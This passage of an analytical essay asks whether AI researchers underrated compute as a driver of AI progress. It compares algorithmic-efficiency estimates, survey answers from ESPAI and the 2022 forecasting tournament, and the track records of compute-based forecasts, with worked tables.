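The estimates are uncertain partly because the largest models also tended to use the newest methods, which makes the effects of size and methods hard to separate. Ho and colleagues did not observe a 22,000-fold saving directly in their data. In a later critique, Parker Whitfill argues that the true gain may be about ten times smaller, which would raise compute's share of the doublings to 64%.

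Newer data suggest a lower share for compute. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year on this scale. With training compute held fixed, better algorithms would have produced a gain of about 0.30 units a year, which leaves slightly under half of the total for compute. Their central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability fell sixfold a year, but the plausible range runs from no fall to 50-fold.

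Most of this uncertainty comes from k, which Ho and colleagues could estimate from only three families of Meta's Llama models. If the largest models' compute grew fivefold a year, compute accounts for 55% of the progress using the k from Llama 2 and 33% using the k from Llama 3.1. Across the confidence intervals, its share could be anywhere from 28% to 87%. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to leave it out.

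### Algorithms that need scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions made up the 22,000-fold gain. They removed later improvements one at a time from small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, and measured how much compute each had saved. Most saved less than half the compute, and together the tested improvements reduced it less than tenfold. Adding published estimates for other inventions brought the total to under 100-fold.

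Much of the missing gain appeared when the researchers trained models of several sizes. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the leading earlier design, grew as the models got better, from 7.9-fold at one level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one. The researchers then extended these trends to the compute of a large 2023 model. At that scale, switching to transformers gave a 352-fold gain, a better rule for balancing model size against training text gave 3.7-fold, and everything else gave 2.6-fold. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360-fold. The first two, which depend on scale, account for 88% of the doublings in that total.

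*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats the matter as settled and calls the simple product of algorithms and compute misspecified. The experiments don't quite justify that confidence. The largest transformer that Gundlach and colleagues trained for this comparison had 29 million parameters, and they extended curves that start at 10¹⁶ FLOP to a budget over a million times larger. They also acknowledge that LSTMs might have scaled better with more careful tuning. Still, when they varied the measured difference between the designs by 25% in either direction, the two changes accounted for most of the gain.

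This result may help explain why ESPAI's respondents ranked hardware above algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms may have become just 20 times more efficient over the whole period for a researcher with only 10¹⁶ FLOP of compute. They estimate a 32-fold gain from hardware over ten years. People who run small experiments could have reported their own experience accurately and still rated algorithms lower than someone at a large company would.

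### Why the shares are not unique

When an algorithm's value depends on scale, there are several ways to divide credit for the same progress between the algorithm and compute. For example, a laboratory might increase its training compute 1,024-fold, or ten doublings, and adopt a new design that reduces the compute needed 8-fold at the old scale and 256-fold at the new one. Its effective compute, measured against the old design, would rise by 18 doublings.

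| How the changes are counted | Credit to compute | Credit to algorithms | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| New design first, then more compute | 15 doublings | 3 doublings | 83% |
| More compute first, then new design | 10 doublings | 8 doublings | 56% |
| Average of the two orders | 12.5 doublings | 5.5 doublings | 69% |

The average is a Shapley value, a share of a joint gain calculated by a rule from game theory. Ho and colleagues used the same rule in 2024 for their range of 60–95%. The shares always add up to 100%, but no experiment could show that 69% is correct and 56% is wrong.

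ESPAI's counterfactual question avoids this particular problem. The imaginary laboratory would have lost 15 of its 18 doublings (83%) without the extra compute, and 8 (44%) without the new design. Both answers are right, even though they add up to 127%.

In the results of Gundlach and colleagues, compute's share of progress also depends on how gains that required scale are credited. They estimate that training compute grew about ten-million-fold over the period, while algorithms provided a 3,360-fold gain. By those figures, compute supplied 67% of the doublings, or 96% if it also gets credit for the gains that depended on scale. The measured speed of algorithmic progress depends on the baseline too. In one of their examples, a series of ever larger transformers with an added improvement gets 63% more efficient each year relative to an LSTM, but makes no progress relative to an ordinary transformer.

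### Reinforcement learning and run-time compute

Reasoning models make recent estimates harder to interpret. They use extra compute both for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and learns from those that succeed, and for producing each answer. The basic equation includes only training compute, so if a model does better because it spends ten times as much computation on each answer, the improvement ends up in the residual and looks like a better algorithm.

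Gundlach and colleagues left reasoning models out of their analysis, but they cite an estimate that the switch to these models was worth as much as ten times more compute in initial training. On the 2025 capability scale of Ho and colleagues, that equals about 0.39 units, more than their estimate for a typical year of algorithmic progress. Ho and colleagues also found that the best models' rate of improvement nearly doubled in about April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, though their method gave false alarms in 38% of simulations in which nothing had changed. Analysts who count reasoning as an algorithm will conclude that compute's share of progress fell, even though companies were finding a new way to use compute at the time.

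Cheaper hardware also looks like a minor factor in the falling price of running models. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tracks the price of reaching a given benchmark score and removes the effect of hardware costs, which it assumes fall by 30% a year. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, the price among the best-value models still fell 3.7-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 1.7 to 8.1. By that central estimate, hardware accounts for only about a fifth of the total fall, measured on a log scale. But the same calculation for all openly available models, not just those offering the best value, shows no clear improvement.

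### Researchers and experiments

The estimates so far leave out the people who do the research. Michael Douglas and Sergiy Verstyuk include them in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, with a standard equation from economics:

research output = A × (computing resources)^0.2 × (researchers)^0.8

Computing resources were measured from American investment in computers and the price of computing power, the number of researchers from employment in computer science, and output from papers, patents or benchmark results. The exponents come from the share of pay in the American research industry, not from a fit to AI's history. Computing resources doubled about every two years, which is five doublings a decade. With an exponent of 0.2, those five doublings are enough to double output once a decade, which is how fast papers and patents grew.

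Douglas and Verstyuk attribute nearly all of the growth in computing to falling prices, the opposite of what happened with the largest training runs. The difference arises because they counted computers across the whole economy and assumed that AI's share of them stayed constant. They doubt that assumption because Nvidia's revenue rose from 3% of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022.

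Applied to ESPAI's questions, the equation implies that halving the number of researchers would have reduced output by 43%. If computing had been four times as expensive by the end of the decade, output would have been 24% lower in the last year and about 13% lower on average over the ten years. The median respondents in 2016 and 2022 estimated reductions of 25–30% for researchers and 50–60% for hardware. By this standard, they overestimated the effect of hardware and underestimated the effect of their own work. The standard is rough, because the share of a budget that goes to salaries may be a poor guide to the effect of losing half the researchers.

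*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* assumes nearly the opposite, that the compute available for experiments limits algorithmic progress. In its model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of METR's time horizon. If researchers are added as a second input, the time horizon's growth rate still falls by about 45%. Almost all progress in the model therefore depends on compute, even though algorithms get about 3.5 times more efficient each year. But the paper assumes the link between experiments and algorithms partly because it is plausible and keeps the mathematics simple, so the result isn't independent evidence of compute's importance.

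### A benchmark answer to the hardware question

These measurements can roughly answer the ESPAI question of how much progress would have been lost if hardware costs had fallen 5-fold instead of 20-fold. The calculation below is only an illustration, and its result depends on its assumptions.

Assume that progress follows the logarithm of training compute, and that compute grew fivefold a year for ten years, the top of Epoch AI's range for the largest models. That is 23.2 doublings. With the same spending and the more expensive hardware, the final models would have had a quarter of the compute, or two doublings less:

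share of progress lost = 2 ÷ 23.2 = about 9%

Algorithms also improved. The 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues implies a 2.7-fold improvement a year, and *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* gives 3.5-fold. A rate between the two, threefold a year, adds 15.8 doublings to the total and reduces the loss to 2 ÷ 39.1, or about 5%.

The loss can also be expressed as a delay. At fivefold growth a year, two doublings take about ten months, so the best models at the end of the decade would have been about ten months behind. If algorithms improved threefold a year regardless, the delay would be about six months. The next table shows how the result varies when one assumption in the first case is changed at a time.

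| Assumption | Progress lost |
|---|---|
| Compute alone matters and grows 5-fold a year | 9% |
| Compute grows 4.1-fold a year | 10% |
| Algorithms also improve 3-fold a year | 5% |
| Algorithms also improve 6-fold a year | 4% |
| Algorithms improve 3-fold a year but slow in proportion to compute | 9% |
| Laboratories also end up spending half as much on training | 13% |
| Laboratories spend four times as much to make up the difference | 0% |
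| Budgets stay flat, so only cheaper hardware adds compute | 46% |
| Progress is proportional to compute, not to its logarithm | 75% |

The growth rate of 4.1 is Gundlach and colleagues' figure for notable models, and the sixfold rate for algorithms is the central estimate from the 2025 study of benchmarks. The fifth row is based on the idea that algorithmic progress depends on experiments. It would also roughly apply if the benefits of better algorithms appeared only in larger models.

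Prices may have fallen by more or less than 20-fold over the decade. The slow trend in AI Impacts' *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017) implies only a 4- to 10-fold fall in ten years. For the graphics chips used in machine learning, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) cites a doubling of price-performance about every two years, or a 32-fold improvement in ten years. If progress depended on compute alone, halving the improvement on a log scale would have reduced progress by 4% to 11% across these estimates.

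The estimated loss is somewhat higher for 2006 to 2016, the decade that respondents in 2016 were looking back on. Douglas and Verstyuk quote estimates that the compute of notable models doubled every 18 months until 2010 and every six months afterwards. That makes about 15 doublings over the decade and a loss of about 14%, still far below the median respondent's answer of 50%.

Someone who thought training compute mattered a great deal could therefore still give a very low number on the hardware question, as with the hypothetical laboratory. In the case with threefold algorithmic progress, training compute supplies about three fifths of all the doublings, but the right answer for hardware is 5%.

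Answers of 50% or 60% are high by this standard, and only the last two rows of the table come close to them. But they may be weak evidence of how respondents viewed compute as a whole. Some respondents may have forgotten about budgets, since the question mentioned only the price of computing. Others may have had a typical university laboratory in mind. If its budget hardly grew, cheaper chips provided nearly all of its additional compute, and 46% is a sensible answer for that kind of research.

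Respondents also gave high answers for algorithms. Under the same assumptions, half as many doublings of algorithmic efficiency would have reduced progress by about 20%, compared with the survey median of 50%. Respondents may have given much more weight to the most recent advances than to earlier ones when measuring progress, or they may have found all five losses hard to estimate. The gap between survey and benchmark is much larger for hardware, so the comparison doesn't suggest that they underrated hardware relative to algorithms.

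### Whether experts systematically discounted compute

The available evidence does not establish that AI researchers systematically underrate hardware and compute. Only one survey question, about the price of hardware, produced numerical answers that can be compared with measurements, and the typical answer was either accurate or too high. CSET asked about compute more broadly, but its 59% strong agreement can't be compared with a measured share. Michael Witbrock's estimate of two thirds for processing power is close to several measured shares, though one research manager can't represent the field.

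The measurements are also consistent with very different opinions. A researcher who gives compute 40% of the credit can cite the 2025 study of benchmarks, and one who gives it 90% can cite the 2024 study of language models. They may agree on every fact and differ only over whether to credit compute or algorithms for the gains from a transformer, which shows its full value in a large model. Only a very low figure for training compute, perhaps 10% or 20%, would clearly conflict with the evidence. Some researchers may well have held that view, but no survey asked a question that would show how many.

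It would be better to ask respondents how much less progress there would have been if, for whatever reason, the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled half as many times over a stated decade. Under the assumptions used here, progress would have been about 30% lower if algorithms had improved at the same pace regardless, and 50% lower if they had slowed along with compute. A median answer of 10% would be good evidence of discounting.

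## Whether those who gave compute more weight forecast better

If experts forecast AI milestones too late because they neglected compute, those who gave it more weight should have forecast more accurately. The most direct test would be to correlate each respondent's rating of compute with the accuracy of that person's forecasts.

ESPAI is an obvious survey for testing this because it asked about both hardware and milestones. AI Impacts posted the anonymised answers from 2022 online, and Grace and colleagues posted those from 2023. They compared HLMI forecasts by region of study, time in the field and number of citations, but did not report a comparison by hardware rating.

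### Few people answered both questions

To keep the 2023 survey short, Grace and colleagues asked each person to forecast only four of 39 tasks, so each task received about 250 forecasts. They also asked only some respondents about inputs to progress. Testing whether people who gave compute more weight forecast better is possible only with those who got both questions. If a tenth of respondents rated hardware, about 25 of the 250 forecasters for any one task would also have rated it.

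The real share was probably higher. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the number of answers ranged from 2,704 on AI's overall impact to 282 on one of three questions about very rapid progress. In 2022, the question about inputs alternated with one about disagreements among researchers. In 2023, 671 people, or 24% of respondents, answered the question about disagreements. If as many answered the question about inputs, each task would have about 60 usable pairs, or fewer if each person rated only three of the five inputs, as in 2016.

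The last column below gives the smallest correlation that a standard test would detect four times out of five.

| Share of respondents who rated hardware | Pairs for one task | Smallest detectable correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25 | 0.53 |
| 24% | 60 | 0.35 |
| 33% | 83 | 0.30 |
| 100% | 250 | 0.18 |

A correlation of 0.35 between one opinion and the accuracy of one forecast would be high. The question format also complicates the comparison, because half of the respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, which produces later forecasts than asking respondents to name years. Comparing only people who had the same format would leave about 30 of the 60 pairs.

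Combining tasks would let an analyst include more people. Suppose ten of the 39 tasks now have a clear outcome. Someone given four tasks at random has a 71% chance of having forecast at least one of those ten, so about 480 of the 671 people would have a forecast to score. The analyst would have to score each forecast against others for the same task, since people who happened to get easy tasks would otherwise look skilful.

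With 480 people, the combined test could detect a correlation of about 0.13. However, most would have only one or two scored forecasts, and the score for a single forecast depends mostly on luck. If only a fifth of the variation in scores came from real differences in skill, a true correlation of 0.30 would appear as about 0.13. The test is therefore worth running, but it could easily miss a real effect.

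A larger sample is available to test whether people who rated hardware highly expected faster progress. In 2023, 1,714 people forecast HLMI, and if 24% of them also rated inputs, the sample would be about 410. This test can't show whose forecasts were better, because HLMI has not arrived. Müller and Bostrom did not find a link in their poll between weight on hardware and earlier dates for HLMI.

The hardware rating is also a doubtful measure of how well someone understood compute. Based on the earlier benchmark calculation, a well-informed respondent might have written 10, while one who had only heard that compute mattered might have written 75. The better-informed person would then count as a sceptic about compute, so a correlation of zero would be weak evidence about the broader claim.

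### Scoring the ESPAI milestones

Scoring the forecasts also requires someone to judge which milestones AI has reached. Grace and colleagues told respondents to treat a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could choose to do it and succeed within a year. A task can therefore be feasible even if no laboratory has done it, so two careful judges may disagree about whether AI can yet fold laundry as well as a shop assistant.

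The fixed-year answers from 2023 are particularly hard to score because the earliest date in most of these questions was 2033, ten years away. Someone who gave a 30% chance by 2033 did not say how likely the task was by 2026. Grace and colleagues filled such gaps by fitting a smooth curve to each person's three answers, but the score for 2026 would then depend heavily on the shape of the curve. The fixed-year answers from 2016 no longer have this problem, because their ten-year mark fell in 2026. But only 64 people rated hardware in 2016, and if half of them had the fixed-year questions, that leaves about 32.

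Changes in forecasts between surveys offer some evidence about their accuracy without scoring them against outcomes. Forecasts that are neither too early nor too late on average should move in both directions as news arrives. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date moved earlier for 21 of the 32 repeated tasks and later for 11, and the average date moved one year earlier. Judged by the 2023 forecasts, then, the 2022 dates were slightly too late on average. The date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier. However, this is only one change between surveys, and it came just after the release of ChatGPT.

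The 2023 survey's forecast dates were later than those from 2016 for 15 of 18 tasks. This shift may partly reflect the survey's design, which makes it weaker evidence that the 2016 forecasts were too early. Grace and colleagues kept the old tasks whether or not they thought AI could already do them, and respondents could only name future dates. If respondents in 2016 had correctly forecast that AI would do a task by 2020, respondents in 2023 still couldn't give a date before 2023, so the forecast would appear to have slipped by at least three years. Asterisk's review, which judged whether the milestones had been met, found the overall pace of the 2016 forecasts about right.

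The forecasts for mathematics may turn out to have been clearly too late. Respondents in 2023 expected AI to take about 20 years longer to routinely prove new theorems worthy of top journals than to write a bestselling novel. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, many with proofs that a computer can check. The milestone also requires the system to come up with the theorems itself. The results without formal proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (October 2026). Even so, a 20-year gap now looks much too long.

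Another of the 2023 tasks was to carry out a machine-learning study and write a paper that a leading conference might accept. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions behind unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Forecasters who put this task well after 2026 may still be right, so researchers' errors vary in direction or size.

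### Training costs in the 2022 tournament

Even where individual forecasters can't be compared, groups of them can. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. Three questions were about inputs to AI: the cost of the largest training run, the lowest price of a fixed amount of computing speed, and the efficiency of image-recognition algorithms. About a third of the experts who answered worked on subjects other than AI, such as biological or nuclear risks.

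With the institute, Rose Hadshar compared these forecasts with the inputs that Epoch AI used in a 2023 model of AI progress.

| | Superforecasters | Experts | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $35 million by the end of 2024 | $60 million by the end of 2024 | $60 million in 2023 |
| Yearly growth in spending | 6–11% | 6–20% | 34–91% |
| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | 1.2- to 1.6-fold | 1.4- to 1.7-fold | 1.6- to 4.5-fold |

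The superforecasters' median forecast for the end of 2024 was below Epoch's estimate for 2023, and the experts' median matched that estimate. If spending had grown at Epoch's rates for one more year, it would have reached $80 million to $115 million in 2024, so both groups' forecasts were probably too low, the superforecasters' more so. In a companion piece on the same tournament, Hadshar found it striking that some of the participants' compute forecasts were inaccurate by 2023, only a year after they made them.

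The growth rates are harder to compare. Epoch's describe recent trends, while the tournament's are averages over the 26 years to 2050, and spending would probably grow more slowly once it became a noticeable part of the economy. Still, growth of 11% a year would increase spending only 15-fold by 2050, an increase that would take four to nine years at Epoch's rates.

Hadshar quotes at length the written reasons many participants gave for expecting so little growth. Forecasters with low estimates started from what projects cost at the time and allowed for a modest increase. One team wrote that the cost of training had been stuck at around $10 million for several years. Another suggested that recent spending had been "just researchers showing off" and that companies would soon stop. Some participants expected a shortage of training text to reduce compute use in the near term, but the compute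 used for the largest models kept growing rapidly.

Several participants gave low forecasts because they thought cheaper chips and better algorithms would let laboratories spend less, not because they had a low opinion of hardware. This view was reasonable but turned out to be a poor guide to the largest models. ESPAI's hardware question would have measured only their optimism about price-performance.

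### Slow growth or little faith in compute

Epoch's Direct Approach model makes it possible to separate two reasons for a late forecast. It uses scaling laws to estimate the compute needed for transformative AI, then estimates when that much compute will be available. Hadshar defines transformative AI as AI that makes the world economy grow by more than 15% in a year. She replaced some of Epoch's inputs with the participants' forecasts and compared the results with the probabilities the participants themselves gave after the tournament.

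| | Superforecasters | Experts | Epoch's own inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's median date | 2065 | 2052 | 2036 |
| Model's probability by 2070 | 53% | 65% | 76% |
| Participants' stated probability by 2070 | 3.75% | 16% | Not applicable |

Slower growth in spending and efficiency delays the model's date by 16 years for the experts and 29 years for the superforecasters, but it explains only part of the gap between the model's probability and each group's stated one. For the superforecasters, slower growth lowers the model's probability for 2070 by 23 points, from 76% to 53%, and their stated probability is another 49 points lower. For the experts, slower growth lowers it by 11 points, and their stated probability is also another 49 points lower.

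Most of the disagreement was therefore about the model itself. The participants may have doubted that so much compute would be enough, or they may have accepted that it would be but expected regulation or slow adoption to keep AI from transforming the economy so quickly. Only the first doubt reflects a low opinion of compute, and the figures don't show which one the participants had.

The growth forecasts alone can still change the dates a lot. The next table shows this for the earlier example of a milestone that needs 12 more doublings of effective compute. It uses each group's growth rates for spending and algorithms, and an assumed doubling time of two years for hardware price-performance.

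| Source of the other growth rates | Doublings a year | Years to the milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.9–1.3 | 9–14 |
| Experts | 1.1–1.5 | 8–11 |
| Epoch AI | 1.6–3.6 | 3–7 |

The experts in the tournament expected more spending than the superforecasters did, and their forecasts were closer to its later level. Their views on transformative AI were also closer to the results of a compute-based model. This fits the claim that attention to compute improves forecasts, but the comparison covers only two groups, and the experts knew more about AI in general. They might have forecast training costs better because they had friends who trained models, even if they thought about compute in the same way.

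### The expert panel's forecasts and reasons

The same institute has surveyed a larger panel since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) covers the first three rounds. The 339 experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and technical staff at leading AI companies. Superforecasters and members of the public also answer the surveys.

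Since many of the same people answer every round, the panel could support a better version of the direct test than ESPAI could. The median expert expected AI to use 7% of American electricity by 2030, about seven times its share at the time. Electricity use is a rough proxy for compute, because it covers running models as well as training them and doesn't reflect improvements in chip efficiency. But the institute could check whether people who expected AI to use more electricity also forecast its abilities more accurately.

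At least one forecast of AI ability can now be checked. The median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030 on the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a set of difficult math problems. In September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the fourth and hardest tier. Epoch had by then corrected the problems, after finding errors in 42% of them, so the score isn't strictly comparable with the forecasts. Still, the median expert almost certainly underestimated progress. The public's median forecast, 50%, was further off. The closest were the roughly 23% of experts who expected a score of 90% or more by 2030.

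It would be useful to know whether those experts were thinking about compute. The experts wrote more than 460,000 words explaining their answers in the first three rounds, which could be used for a comparison. But counting mentions of compute would not be enough, because superforecasters write longer answers than experts (47% of their answers were over 100 words, against 25% of the experts'), and longer answers mention more topics of every kind, including compute.

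A mention of compute can also support either a fast or a slow forecast. In the 2022 tournament, one team argued that limited compute would push researchers to make AI more efficient, while another thought that limits on the size of data centres might hold back the largest experiments. Both would count as citing compute, so a reader would have to record which way each argument went, preferably without seeing the forecast. A reader who knows that someone predicted fast progress will tend to find reasons for it.

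The panel's forecasts vary enough to make the comparison worthwhile. Murphy and colleagues calculate that about half of the total variation comes from disagreement between experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. If attention to compute explained much of that disagreement, the link should be visible in the experts' written reasons.

Comparisons between groups are less promising here than in 2022. Experts and superforecasters mostly agreed in the first three rounds, with experts expecting slightly faster progress. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the institute reported median dates for artificial general intelligence of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, assuming it arrives before 2100. On that question, superforecasters expected faster progress than experts, so it is risky to treat either group as the one that gives compute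 more weight.

The institute itself said in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest the panel's median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This supports the first step of the claim, that forecasts were late, at least for benchmarks, but it doesn't show whether they were late because experts gave compute little weight.

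### Forecasts that started from compute

People who explicitly built forecasts on compute have a mixed record, with errors in both directions.

Respondents to the Gruetzemacher survey had thought OpenAI's 2018 compute trend was likely to last, but it led to some of the most obvious overestimates. One team in the 2022 tournament calculated that, to stay on the trend, the largest experiment of 2021 would have had to cost between $200 million and $1.5 billion, roughly 40 to 330 times the figure of about $4.6 million it gave for GPT-3. The trend implied 12 doublings of training compute within three and a half years, but at the pace Epoch measured, they would have taken five to six years.

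Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, erred in the other direction. Her 2020 model compares the compute needed for transformative AI with estimates of the computation in human brains and in evolution. Hadshar recounts that Cotra put the median date at 2050, then moved it to 2040 two years later. Few people have made compute more central to a forecast, yet a later review found that she had underestimated the growth in effective compute. She had warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model, and that her hardware price forecasts were the most likely to be "knowably mistaken".

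Leaders of the largest AI companies have given some of the earliest dates for human-level or superhuman AI, which Murphy and colleagues summarise as between 2026 and 2029. These leaders have invested billions of dollars in compute, so their forecasts can help test whether belief in compute leads people to predict dates that are too early. It is too soon to judge the forecasts, and judging them will be hard without an agreed definition of human-level AI.

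One good forecast is weak evidence for the method behind it. Admirers of compute-based forecasting often cite Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year account of the future published in 2021. A good forecast made five years ahead deserves credit, but many people write about the future of AI, and readers share the old forecasts that came true and forget the rest. If 50 people publish forecasts based on compute and each has a one in ten chance of looking prescient, about five will look prescient even if compute gives them no advantage.

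A fair comparison would need a list of forecasters chosen before anyone knew the results, including people who reasoned from algorithms, expert opinion or no particular basis. The forecasters would also need to have answered the same questions. Kokotajlo described a sequence of events in prose, Cotra estimated the date of an economic transformation, and ESPAI's respondents estimated when AI could do narrow tasks such as sorting long lists, so no single score can rank the three fairly.

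### Short timelines and inside knowledge

Even a well-designed test could fail to separate insight into compute from general optimism about AI. People who think compute is the main driver of progress tend to expect rapid progress in everything, because they have watched compute grow rapidly. When AI advances quickly, anyone who expected rapid progress will score well, whatever their view of compute.

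The effect can be shown with the Brier score, a common measure of accuracy. It is the average, over all the questions, of the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower scores are better. In this example, one forecaster gives every milestone a 70% chance and the other gives every milestone 40%.

| Milestones reached, out of ten | Score of the 70% forecaster | Score of the 40% forecaster |
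|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.22 |

Suppose one forecaster expects fast progress and another expects slow progress, but neither knows which milestones AI will reach first. The first will be more accurate if progress is fast and less accurate if it is slow. A comparison that covers only a period of rapid progress, such as the years since 2022, will make the first forecaster look skilled, and any view that goes with short timelines, including giving compute more weight, will look like the reason.

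Choosing only milestones that have already happened makes this worse, because a forecast that put them later can never be right. An analyst should instead pick a date and score the forecasts for every task, whether or not AI could do it by then.

ESPAI's tasks allow a sharper test. Some, such as writing essays or simple programs, depend mostly on the kind of learning that larger training runs have improved. Others, such as folding laundry, wiring a house and running a five-kilometre race on two legs, also require capable robots. Respondents with real insight into compute should have predicted earlier dates than their colleagues for the first kind of task, but not much earlier for the second. General optimists should have predicted earlier dates for both. Each respondent was given four random tasks, so few will have had a good mixture of the two kinds, and the comparison would have to be between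 groups with high and low hardware ratings.

Where respondents studied could also produce a misleading correlation. Grace and colleagues found that respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others. If those respondents also rated hardware higher, hardware ratings and HLMI forecasts would be correlated even if neither influenced the other. An analyst could control for this, because the survey recorded where people studied.

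Inside knowledge is harder to allow for. CSET found that heavy users of compute gave it more credit for progress, and these people may also hear about strong results before publication. If they forecast well, the early news could be the reason. But the evidence that insiders expect faster progress is weak. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people in industry, and in ESPAI neither citations nor years in the field significantly affected forecasts of HLMI. These categories are broad, however, and could hide an effect of inside knowledge. Most people in industry have never seen an unreleased model from a leading laboratory, and the few who have could differ greatly from the rest without changing the average much.
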